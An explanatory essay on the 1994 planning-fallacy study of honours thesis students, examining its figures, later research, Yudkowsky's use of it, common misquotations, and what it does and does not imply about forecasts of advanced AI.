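# The 1994 thesis study of the planning fallacy and its use in writing on AI risk

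## What did the 1994 thesis study measure, and what did it find?

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go as planned despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported five studies of it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The first study followed psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, cited the result in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, and the planning fallacy has since become a common argument about AI forecasts.

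Dale Griffin, one of the article's three authors, described how the idea began in a podcast interview, UBC-DIBS's *A Personal History of Behavioural Insights* (2025). Kahneman was writing a textbook with other professors in Jerusalem, and the group guessed that it would take two years. They also said that earlier textbooks had taken five, but that this one would go more efficiently. Griffin says this was the planning fallacy because the professors admitted what had happened before and still made the low guess; a low guess alone would not qualify. As he remembers it, Kahneman and Tversky offered little more than the anecdote and the remark that everyone would recognise it. Griffin set out to collect data with his colleague Michael Ross and Roger Buehler, a student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. The article grew out of Buehler's doctoral dissertation.

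To explain the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people planning their own work take the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the project at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, adds up the days needed for the sink and the fridge. Taking the outside view means predicting from how long similar past projects took, including the basement that ran late because the contractor fell ill. Those past projects are called the reference class. Buehler and his co-authors suggested three reasons why people leave out past projects. Predicting focuses their attention on the future, it is often hard to say which past projects count as similar, and people attribute old delays to causes they don't expect to recur.

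### The telephone survey

For Study 1, the researchers wanted a hard test of people's optimism, so they chose a project that mattered to the people doing it and was already near its end. An interviewer telephoned 37 students (27 women and 10 men) in the final semester of Waterloo's honours thesis course. Each student predicted, as accurately as possible, when they would submit (the best estimate). Each also gave a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could" (the best case) and a date "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could" (the worst case), with the order of these two questions varied from student to student. The course coordinator then recorded the day each thesis came in, so the outcome did not depend on anyone's memory.

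All the figures are in days from the telephone survey call. A completion time of 55.5 days is therefore the time from the call to submission, and students had done most of the work on their theses before the call.

| | Best estimate | Best-case prediction | Worst-case prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted days | 33.9 | 27.4 | 48.6 |
| Mean actual days | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Mean difference (predicted minus actual) | −21.6 | −28.1 | −6.9 |
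| Mean absolute error, in days | 22.6 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Share who finished by the predicted date | 29.7% | 10.8% | 48.7% |
| Correlation of predicted with actual days | .77 | .73 | .72 |

The students took about 64% longer than their best estimates, a gap far too large to put down to chance (t(32) = 3.43, p < .002). The gap from the best-case prediction was larger still (t(32) = 4.11), while the gap from the worst-case prediction was not statistically significant (t(32) = 1.03). Dividing each mean gap by its t value gives the standard error, which can be used to calculate a rough 95% interval. The interval is about 9 to 34 days late for the best estimate, and about 7 days early to 21 days late for the worst-case prediction. On average, these 33 students overran even their worst-case predictions, but the sample is too small to establish that such students generally do.

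The students' predicted dates were too early as a group, but students who gave later dates did tend to submit later. The correlation was .77, which is high for any forecast of behaviour. Buehler and colleagues stress that the predictions carried a good deal of information despite the bias.

The researchers did not ask the students in Study 1 how their earlier projects had gone, so the study shows that students underestimated how long their theses would take but does not test the other half of the definition. For that half, the researchers relied at this point on a separate classroom survey, in which students reported finishing about two thirds of their previous projects later than they had expected.

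### Four missing students and a long tail

The means include only 33 of the 37 students. The other four had not finished their theses when the researchers stopped keeping records, two semesters after the survey, so they had no submission dates to count.

The percentages, though, fit a total of 37 students. Eleven out of 37 is 29.7% and four out of 37 is 10.8%, while no whole number of students out of 33 gives either figure. Eighteen out of 37 is 48.65%, which the paper prints as 48.7%. In Study 2, the authors say explicitly that they counted unfinished projects in the percentages but not in the means, and they call the resulting estimate of the bias conservative.

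The 55.5-day average covers only the 33 students who finished, so it leaves out the four slowest. Suppose, for illustration, that two semesters are about 240 days and that each of these four took at least that long. The 33 finishers account for 33 × 55.5 = 1,831.5 days and the other four for at least 960, so the mean for all 37 would be at least 2,791.5 / 37, or about 75 days. The true figure is unknown, and some of the four may never have submitted.

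The 18 students who met their worst-case date were almost certainly all among the 33 finishers, so about 55% of the finishers met it. Finishers still overran that date by 6.9 days on average, because a few ran very late and pulled the mean up.

A footnote in the paper describes how the errors were distributed. Many students finished within 5 or 10 days of their best estimates, virtually none finished much earlier, and a long tail of students finished far later. The mean overrun of 21.6 days therefore does not represent the typical student well. Errors in the worst-case predictions were spread more evenly around zero, with markedly pessimistic predictions about as common as extremely optimistic ones.

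This is why the worst-case predictions were less biased but no more accurate. Bias is the average of the signed errors, so early and late misses cancel, whereas absolute error ignores the signs. The table's figures imply that late finishes added about 22 days per student to the absolute error of the best estimates, and early finishes about half a day. For the worst-case predictions, late finishes added about 15 days and early finishes about 8, so the total barely changed (22.6 days for the best estimates, 23.2 for the worst-case predictions). Imagining the worst made the average predicted date about two weeks later. This improved the forecasts of students who finished very late and worsened those of students who had been nearly right, without helping any of them tell which group they were in.

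The same would be true of any flat correction. In the interview, Griffin says his own rule of thumb is to add 50% to everything. Applied to the average best estimate, this gives about 51 days, which is much closer to the actual time, but it still would not identify the students in the tail. Such a correction can still be useful. Buehler and his co-authors point out that the best strategy depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a student who may lose a job offer by submitting months late, an estimate that is too long does less harm than one that is too short.

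### What Studies 2 to 4 add

Study 1 left room for other explanations. A thesis is an unusually large task, and this course set no external deadline. The students may also have wanted to impress the interviewer, or they may have named the date they hoped for rather than the one they expected.

In Study 2, 104 undergraduates each described one school project and one other task that they meant to finish within the week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. The researchers told some of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions, which should have discouraged them from trying to impress, but this made no difference. School projects took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and the other tasks took 9.2 against a predicted 5.0. Students were on average 74% sure of finishing the school project by the date they gave, but only 37% did. The students reported their own completion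 times, so this evidence is weaker than the coordinator's records.

For the 62 students whose school project had a deadline from their instructor, the work was due in 12.9 days on average. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, and about four in five met the deadline. Their actual completion times correlated closely with the deadlines (.82), while their predictions did so only weakly (.23).

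In Study 3, the researchers tested for the inside view directly by asking 78 students to say aloud every thought they had while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts concerned plans for the task, 3% concerned problems that might come up, and 7% concerned past experience of any kind. Most of those memories were of successes. These results are consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's account, but the students who mentioned the past were not measurably better at predicting. That comparison was a weak test because there were so few mentions.

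Study 4 tested the remedy in an experiment with 123 students. They had to complete a computer tutorial of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how far ahead of deadlines they usually finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out what date it implied for the tutorial, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how they might finish on that date.

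Recalling past experience made little difference by itself. Students who did only that predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, while those who made a prediction without any preparation predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Students who also connected the past to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, against 29% of the unprepared group. The full exercise eliminated the bias but didn't make individual predictions more accurate, since the average miss was 1.9 days with it and 1.8 without any preparation.

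It would be too quick to call this a victory for the outside view. The students remembered finishing assignments about one day before the deadline, and had they predicted on that basis they would have been far too pessimistic, because they finished the tutorial well ahead of time. Their predictions did not in fact correlate with what they remembered. The authors concede that the exercise may have worked simply by making people imagine a gloomier future, with the past playing no part, and they say they have no compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own performance to predict more accurately. (Study 5 turned to outside observers, who predicted later dates for the students than the students had for themselves.)

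### A rival explanation

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a different cause in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events* (2005). Kahneman and Tversky held that people neglect usable information about the past. On the memory-bias account, people do consult their memories, but they remember tasks as shorter than they were and so predict short times for the next one. The difference matters in practice, because reminding people of past tasks doesn't help if they misremember how long those tasks took.

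Some later evidence favours the explanation that people misremember how long tasks took. Roy (2014), in *Belief in Optimism Might Be More Problematic Than Actual Optimism*, reviews experiments in which factors that distorted people's memory of a task's length also distorted their predictions in the same direction. People with more experience of a task often underestimate its length more, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames the neglect of experience. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told college students how long they had actually taken on an earlier, similar task before asking for a prediction. The students counted paper in one experiment and wrote essays in another. Roy counts this kind of correction among the very few interventions that reduce both the bias and the error, which the exercise in Study 4 did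 not do.

Griffin and Buehler published a comment on the 2005 article, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie published a reply whose title refers to memory bias and "its coexistence with the planning fallacy". Coexistence seems the sensible conclusion to the general dispute, because the two mechanisms do not exclude each other.

For the thesis students, memory bias seems the weaker explanation, because few of them can have had an earlier honours thesis to misremember. *Backward planning: effects of planning direction on predictions of task completion time* also distinguishes completion time from working time. People can be too optimistic about the date they will finish without underestimating the work involved. A student might correctly estimate that forty hours of writing remained and still submit three weeks late because other courses filled the days. Study 1 recorded only dates, so we can't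 tell from it how much of the overrun came from misjudging the amount of work and how much from misjudging when the work would get done.

### Replication

No published study seems to have repeated Study 1 with thesis students, the same three questions and an independent record of submission dates, so the exact figures come only from one class at one university. There is much more evidence for the general tendency to finish later than predicted. *Backward planning* cites work by several research groups between 1994 and 2012, on personal, academic and job-related tasks, and treats the bias as robust.

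Attempts to reduce the planning fallacy have been less successful. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame it by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce that result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and did not find the effect.

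## What did Yudkowsky use the study to show?

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky used the thesis study as evidence that people are overconfident in general. The passage makes no claim about when AI will arrive. The chapter was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, and Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006. He wrote it for people who estimate the chances of disasters such as asteroid strikes, engineered viruses and nanotechnological war. The chapter covers about ten ways such estimates can go wrong, and the thesis study appears in the section on calibration.

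Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa to show how far most people fall short of this. They asked general-knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, and people answered each with a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Out of 1,000 ranges, about 20 should have missed the true value, but 426 did. Another group gave a "minimum" and a "maximum" instead, and 47% of the true values still fell outside. Experts can do just as badly. Seven geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, with bounds meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of their ranges contained it.

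Yudkowsky then describes the planning fallacy as overconfidence in planning. His description is looser than Kahneman and Tversky's definition, and it fits Study 1 better because the study did not test what the students knew about their past projects.

Yudkowsky writes that students took 55 days, 22 longer than they had anticipated and seven longer than their worst-case predictions. Buehler and colleagues give 55.5, 21.6 and 6.9, so his figures are right apart from rounding. He also says that the researchers waited until the students were nearing the end of their year-long projects, which should keep readers from thinking that a whole thesis took 55 days. He doesn't mention that the seven-day gap was not statistically significant. Nor does he mention the four students who had still not finished when the records stopped, though they would have helped his case.

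The thesis study is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, because the interviewer did not ask the students how sure they were of their predictions, and people can predict too early a date without being sure of it. The worst-case question comes closest to measuring confidence, because it is similar to asking for the longest time the thesis could take. Study 2 in the same article measured confidence, so it would have supported Yudkowsky's point more directly.

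### Two companion studies

Yudkowsky fills this gap with a 1995 article by the same three psychologists. They asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Yudkowsky does not give the number of students, but he does give the results:

| How sure the students were | Share who finished by that date |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

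This is overconfidence in the strict sense, because each date came with a probability. If the students had been well calibrated, one in a hundred would have missed the 99% date, but 55 in a hundred did. They also didn't push their dates back nearly far enough as the required confidence rose. Another 25% of them should have finished between the 50% date and the 75% date, but only 6% did.

About the same share of students met their 99% dates as met their worst-case dates in the thesis study (48.7%). The two groups were different students with different projects, so the match may be a coincidence. In both groups, though, only about half the students met a date they had intended to be very safe.

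The other study Yudkowsky cites alongside this one is *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000). He reports that predictions based on realistic "best guess" scenarios were indistinguishable from those based on hoped-for "best case" scenarios. He concludes that people asked for the most probable course of events imagine everything going to plan.

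The result comes from the first of five experiments. Eighty-one undergraduates each picked an assignment due within three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each student to describe a realistic, best-case or worst-case scenario for completing it. After writing, each student gave the date they would finish if events followed the scenario, and then the date they actually expected to finish.

Dates based on the realistic scenarios fell an average of 1.4 days before the deadline, compared with 2.4 days for the best-case scenarios. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. The reported averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval of about zero to two days for the difference. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a day, so "indistinguishable" is a little strong. Independent raters could tell the two kinds of scenario apart and scored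 the best-case ones as more optimistic (8.5 against 7.4 on a ten-point scale).

The content of the scenarios supports Yudkowsky's reading better than the dates do. On average, the students' realistic scenarios mentioned half a problem, their best-case scenarios almost none, and their worst-case scenarios nearly six, so the realistic scenarios were much closer to the best case than to the worst.

In the thesis study, by contrast, students' best-case dates were on average 6.5 days earlier than their best estimates. The same students gave both dates, which probably led them to separate the two deliberately, whereas Newby-Clark and colleagues' students each wrote only one scenario. Either way, people's best estimates lean towards the best case without being identical to it.

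### Is reality usually worse than the "worst case"?

Yudkowsky generalises from these studies that reality "usually delivers results somewhat worse than the 'worst case'", but the evidence he cites does not support this.

In the thesis study, 19 of the 37 students missed their worst-case date. With so few students, the true share who would miss it could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The average overrun of a week adds little support for Yudkowsky's argument, because it comes from a few very late students.

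Newby-Clark and colleagues found the opposite of what Yudkowsky describes. In their first experiment, students who had written worst-case scenarios predicted that in those scenarios they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline. They finished 0.1 days before it, which was significantly earlier than they had predicted (p = .002). In the third experiment, students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, and on average they again finished slightly earlier than the worst case, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

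Deadlines probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A student with an essay due on Friday can't easily hand it in two months late, but the thesis course had no external deadline, and its slowest students ran on for months. Yudkowsky's claim might hold on average for open-ended projects, where a few extreme delays can outweigh many modest ones. The thesis study is too small to establish this, and even if it were true, it would not mean that most such projects overrun their worst-case estimates.

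The 1995 percentages come closer to supporting Yudkowsky, since 55% of those students missed the date they were 99% sure they would meet. But such a date is not the same as a prediction of when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could.

Newby-Clark and colleagues also found that students could imagine trouble when asked to, but doing so did not change what they expected. In the first experiment, their final predictions were about the same whichever scenario they had written. In the second, 107 students wrote three different scenarios in a row, and their final predictions were in line with the first, which was usually the most hopeful. Both the students and outside raters judged the gloomier scenarios less plausible. The students did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting for someone else.

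### The 2007 post

Yudkowsky had already written about the subject for a wider audience in a 2007 blog post, *Planning Fallacy*. The post uses the 13%, 19% and 45% from the 1995 article and does not mention the thesis figures. It cites the 1994 article only once, to support a sentence about the Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to open in 1963 for $7 million and which opened in 1973 for $102 million. Buehler and his co-authors use that anecdote in their opening paragraph to introduce the topic.

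The post contains the same line about the "worst case", and Yudkowsky adds that people asked to picture the worst still don't picture enough going wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly six problems per worst-case scenario that Newby-Clark and colleagues counted. The students pictured these problems but then disregarded them.

Unlike the chapter, the post offers a remedy, which is to take the outside view. Yudkowsky cites a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before. In another study he cites, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

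These examples support the outside view more strongly than the 1994 article does. In Study 4, relying on memory would have made the students far too pessimistic. Yudkowsky also recommends asking experienced outsiders, who he says are often much more accurate, but in Study 5 Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers overestimated how long other people would take.

Yudkowsky says the remedy applies only when a project is broadly similar to a set of earlier ones. He later relied heavily on this condition in arguments about AI.

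### His warnings about using the research

Almost immediately after the thesis passage, Yudkowsky warns that calibration research is "dangerous knowledge" because it is so tempting to apply selectively. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident can use the finding to dismiss every expert they disagree with, while trusting their own opinions as much as before. He says he avoids discussing the research unless he has already covered confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. He covers it earlier in the chapter, citing experiments by Taber and Lodge on political arguments. In those experiments, the people who knew most about politics were also the most prone to biased reasoning, because they had more arguments to use against facts they disliked.

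He also says the research applies to experts' confident opinions, not to calculations based on actuarial data or on a precise, well-tested model. Experts who say that something has a one-in-a-million chance are wrong far more often than that, but the odds of winning a lottery can be calculated.

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns against treating a charge of bias as a refutation. He argues that critics should first show where an opponent's facts are wrong, and that if the facts are right, the psychology hardly matters. For example, the journalist Joel Garreau had seemed to regard a scenario in which a machine mind improves slowly as more mature than one in which it improves very fast. Yudkowsky replies that the speed of improvement is a technical question and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". The same objection applies to anyone who cites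 the planning fallacy to settle whether AI progress will be slow or fast.

### A withdrawn forecast

The chapter gives only one forecast of when AI would be developed, an old one of Yudkowsky's that he rejects in the conclusion. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By the time he wrote the chapter, he considered this "complete gibberish" and could not say where the numbers had come from.

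Yudkowsky presents the mistake as an overly detailed scenario and objects that he had no basis for such a tight range. He doesn't attribute it to the planning fallacy or say that the date was too early. Correcting for the planning fallacy would have moved the forecast later, whereas his criticism is a reason to widen the range in both directions.

The window closed at the end of 2025. Yudkowsky did not define AI in his sentence, so whether the forecast was right depends on the definition. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose systems that could hold a conversation, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, which would have counted as AI by many people's standards in 2008. If he meant a machine that matches the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, the forecast was wrong, because no one had built one. AI has advanced so quickly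 since then that the forecast may turn out to have missed by only a few years. A single miss would not show that 90% was the wrong probability, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. The peak in 2018 was too early under either definition.

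## Which common versions of the figures are wrong?

Popular retellings of the thesis study usually copy the averages correctly, but some writers misunderstand what the averages measure. The most consequential mistake is treating 55.5 days as the time it takes to write a thesis.

The 1994 study counted days from a telephone call in the final semester, when the students' theses were nearly done. Two websites give the impression that the students expected to write a whole thesis in five weeks and took eight. Greenberg (2015), writing for Clearer Thinking, puts the average time they took "to complete these papers" at about 56 days. *Planning Fallacy*, on Changing Minds, says the researchers asked how long a thesis would take and got an average answer of 33.9 days.

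The phrase "how long" causes some of the confusion. The interviewer asked the students when they would submit their theses, and the researchers later converted the dates into numbers of days. Silvestre, in *What Is The Planning Fallacy and How To Beat It Down?*, quotes the study as asking students "how long it would take to finish their senior theses". He presents this as the 1994 article's wording, but it matches a popular online encyclopaedia's entry almost word for word. "Finish" is accurate if readers already know that the theses were under way, but other readers will probably take it to mean the whole job.

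### A 64% overrun or a 6% one

The percentage overrun depends on when you start counting. The students submitted 21.6 days later than their best estimates, an overrun of 64% on the 33.9 days they thought they had left. Yudkowsky describes the theses as year-long projects, and 21.6 days is about 6% of a year, or about 9% if "year-long" means an academic year of roughly eight months.

The students in the study were near the end of their theses when they predicted a finishing date, and they ran about three weeks past it. The study therefore does not show that people should multiply every plan by 1.6. A student who did this at the start of a twelve-month thesis would allow 19 months.

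The 6% figure is no better as a general correction, because the study covers only the last stretch of the work. Nobody recorded what dates the students had in mind when they began, and some students may already have been months behind those dates when the interviewer called. A plan made at the outset could easily miss by more than 6%.

Even for short-range predictions, the other studies in the same article don't agree on a multiplier:

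| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis (Study 1) | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 |
| School project (Study 2) | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 |
| Other personal task (Study 2) | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 |
| School assignment (Study 3) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 |
| Computer tutorial, no preparation (Study 4) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 |

Some of this variation may come from the order of the questions. Students in Study 3 wrote down their deadline before predicting, while those in Study 2 gave it afterwards. Buehler and colleagues point to this difference because predictions followed the deadlines closely in Study 3 (a correlation of .87) but only weakly in Study 2. If question order can change predictions that much, a ratio from one survey is a poor guide to other projects.

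### How many students missed their worst-case date?

A primer on planning, part of an online series on practical rationality, says that only about 30% of students finished by the date they gave for the case where everything went badly. That figure is for their best estimates, which 11 of the 37 students met. Eighteen students, or 48.7%, met their worst-case date.

About half of the students finished by the date they gave when asked for the worst case. That is poor for a date meant to be safe, but clearly better than their record with the dates they thought likely. The error matters a good deal because it makes the students seem nearly as bad at naming a safe date as at naming a likely one.

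Greenberg gives the average worst-case prediction and the average completion time, then says that only about 30% of the students finished in the time they had estimated. This is correct, but the 30% refers to the students' best estimates, which averaged 33.9 days, and he never mentions those. His readers have seen only the worst-case estimate, so they will naturally but mistakenly assume that 30% finished by their worst-case date.

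The same primer appears to have swapped two citations. It cites the 1994 article for the finding that 45% of students finished by the date they were 99% sure of, and the 1995 article for the worst-case question. The swap hardly changes the lesson because the percentages are close (45% and 48.7%), but the 99% question isn't in the thesis study.

*Planning Fallacy*, a lesson for students published by Academy 4SC, says that a majority of the students exceeded their own worst-case estimates. It bases this on averages: the average thesis took 55.5 days, and the average worst-case estimate was 48.6. Those averages don't show how many students exceeded their estimates. Of the 33 students who finished, 18 did so by their worst-case date, so most of that group did not exceed theirs.

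The article's averages show roughly how this happened. The 18 students who met their worst-case date finished about 15 days before it on average, or about 270 days in total. The other 15 finishers missed it by about 33 days on average, or about 500 in total. The difference is nearly 230 days, which divided by the 33 finishers gives the average overrun of 6.9 days.

If the four unfinished theses are counted as misses, 19 of the 37 students overran their worst-case predictions, a majority by one. "About half" is accurate whether or not they are counted this way. It is also correct to say that students overran these predictions "on average" or "as a group", provided nobody takes this to mean that most of them did.

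### Smaller slips

Many writers say the study had 37 students and then give the averages, which cover only the 33 who finished. The numbers are correct, but readers aren't told that the averages leave out the four slowest students.

*The Planning Fallacy*, an anonymous interactive page, also overstates the overrun past the students' worst-case estimate, putting it at 20%. The correct figure is 14%, or 6.9 days on an average estimate of 48.6. The gap was too small to be statistically significant, so neither percentage deserves much weight.

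Rolf Dobelli understates the overrun. In *Planning Fallacy*, a chapter from a bestselling book, he writes that students needed 50% more time than planned and seven days more than their worst-case date. These figures are inconsistent, because 50% more than the planned 33.9 days is about 51 days, only two days past the average worst-case date. The seven days are right, but the 50% should be 64%. He also says the students gave two dates, a realistic one and a worst-case one, when they gave three.

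Readers could also take "best estimate" to mean "best case", especially as the article's table labels the 33.9-day column "Best". This would undermine the argument, which depends on students missing the date they actually expected. Missing a best-case date is not evidence of optimism, because hardly anyone expects to meet one.

Changing Minds comes close to this confusion. Its page mentions a rule of thumb among project managers, to at least double a best-case estimate, and then cites only one prediction from the study, 33.9 days. Doubling the students' best-case prediction of 27.4 days gives 54.8, almost exactly the average completion time. Doubling 33.9 gives 67.8, which is 12 days too many. The close match for the best case is probably luck, but the comparison shows how much the rule's result depends on which estimate is doubled.

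Academy 4SC also writes that the students predicted dates that were too early despite knowing about their previous failures. That may well be true, but Study 1 did not test it.

*The Planning Fallacy*, a short page from the behavioural science nonprofit ideas42, gets every number right, including the share of students who finished by their most pessimistic date, but leaves out when the count began. It also cites the study as evidence that the fallacy persists even when people are warned about it, though nobody had warned the thesis students.

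### What did the worst-case question ask?

A writer who copies every figure correctly still has to decide what the students meant by their worst-case dates. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued about this under a June 2022 post on "Murphyjitsu" (listed in LessWrong's *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*). Murphyjitsu is a planning exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Planners imagine that their plan has failed, ask what went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and repeat until a failure would surprise them. The post cited the worst-case averages as evidence that even people who know Murphy's law plan badly for it.

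One commenter found the students' answers baffling. The commenter argued that the literal answer is "never", because the thesis would not get done if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. On this view, students who named a date seven weeks away had either misunderstood the question or not tried very hard to answer it.

Others replied that most people would instead take the question to mean when the thesis would be finished if the process went badly, assuming it got finished at all. Students need to hand in a thesis to graduate, so they had good reason to ignore the possibility of working on it for twenty years. Another commenter argued that "never" is a possible answer for almost any project, so it doesn't help a planner. An engineer who answers "six months, because new materials could take five months to arrive" has identified a problem that someone can work on.

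The first commenter still disagreed, arguing that if the students were assuming they would finish, the worst case was the last day the university would accept the thesis, and they had not given that date either. The commenter also suspected that the students had made up a number larger than the one before.

The interviewer's wording supports the people who defended the students. Each student was asked when they would finish the thesis if everything went as poorly as it could, and asking when something will happen normally assumes that it will. But the four unfinished theses make "never" a less far-fetched answer than the defenders supposed. Without an external deadline, it is also less clear that there was a last day for the students to name.

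It is harder to judge whether the students just made up a larger number. On average, the worst-case date was 14.7 days later than the best estimate. If every student had added the same two weeks, the worst-case dates would have correlated with the actual dates exactly as well as the best estimates did, and the two correlations are close (.72 and .77). But the students must have added different amounts, because a flat addition would also have left the errors just as lopsided, and Buehler and colleagues found them noticeably more even.

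This weakens the claim that people can't imagine a bad enough case. If the students took the question literally, no date could have been late enough, so giving one isn't evidence of what they could imagine. If they assumed they would finish, as seems more likely, many were probably describing an unpleasant but ordinary delay. The interviewer recorded only the dates, so nobody knows what troubles the students pictured. When Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to write down worst-case scenarios, the students described plenty of problems.

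Both readings support the narrower claim that the dates were too early to be safe. About half the students missed their worst-case dates, so such a date is no use for deciding when to promise the work to someone else. One commenter proposed treating these dates as ordinary forecasts, since the students were about as likely to finish before them as after. That would have worked for this class, but the students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study had deadlines and tended to finish slightly before their worst-case dates, so the even split may not hold elsewhere.

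The researchers in the 1995 study avoided the ambiguity by asking for a probability, because a student can be 99% sure of a date without deciding whether the worst case includes giving up.

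## Does the study tell us anything about when advanced AI will arrive?

The thesis study doesn't show when advanced AI will arrive, and it gives no reliable way to correct anyone else's forecast. The planning fallacy still comes up in three arguments about AI. Companies building AI may be too optimistic about when they will succeed, because they are predicting their own projects. Forecasters who write step-by-step scenarios may describe a future in which too little goes wrong. And safety researchers may finish later than they plan, perhaps after the systems they meant to make safe have arrived.

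### Builders and outsiders

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive within five years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites these predictions as a reason to take early dates seriously. A sceptic could reply that the executives, like the thesis students, were predicting when their own work would succeed.

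Professional teams do make this mistake. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. But they also point out that promoters of large construction projects may give low estimates on purpose, to win political approval. An executive who needs investors has a similar motive, so an early date for AGI could be meant to attract funding.

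Even if builders are too optimistic, outsiders may not predict any better. Study 5 of the 1994 article tested this with 123 undergraduates as observers. The researchers paired each observer with one of the 41 students in Study 4 who had predicted, without any preparation, when they would finish a computer tutorial. Every observer saw the student's deadline and prediction. Some also read what the student had been thinking while predicting, some read how early the student usually finished assignments, and some read both.

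| Who made the prediction | Mean predicted days | Mean actual days | Mean absolute error, in days | Share of students who finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Observers who read the student's thoughts | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 65.9% |
| Observers who read the student's usual finishing times | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68.3% |
| Observers who read both | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 70.7% |

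The students' predictions were 1.3 days too early on average, and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. The observers were no more accurate overall. But 48% of them mentioned the student's past when explaining their prediction, while only 2.4% of the students had mentioned their own past.

Relying on the past misled the observers here because the students finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished such work. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to make the opposite mistake when a task takes longer than similar ones did. Outsiders can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on whether the present project is going faster or slower than past ones.

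### How past AI forecasts turned out

The history of AI forecasts is more relevant to this question than students' assignments are. Muehlhauser (2016) studied that history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, after encountering the view that past hype about AI was a reason to expect current forecasts to be too optimistic. He found that forecasts were over-optimistic between 1956 and about 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

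Later writers have exaggerated the early hype about AI, though. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away. Muehlhauser also examined 65 forecasts, but he drew no strong conclusions because about 70% of them came from just three groups of people.

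An outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, attacked the AI methods of the day in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

More recently, outsiders have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated it the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd mostly underestimated progress too. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

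This looks like Study 5, in that builders' forecasts were too early and outsiders' were too late, and part of the explanation may be the same. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, but the faster one continued. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar mistake. She works at METR, which measures what AI can do. In January 2026 she predicted, based mainly on the trend since 2019, that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

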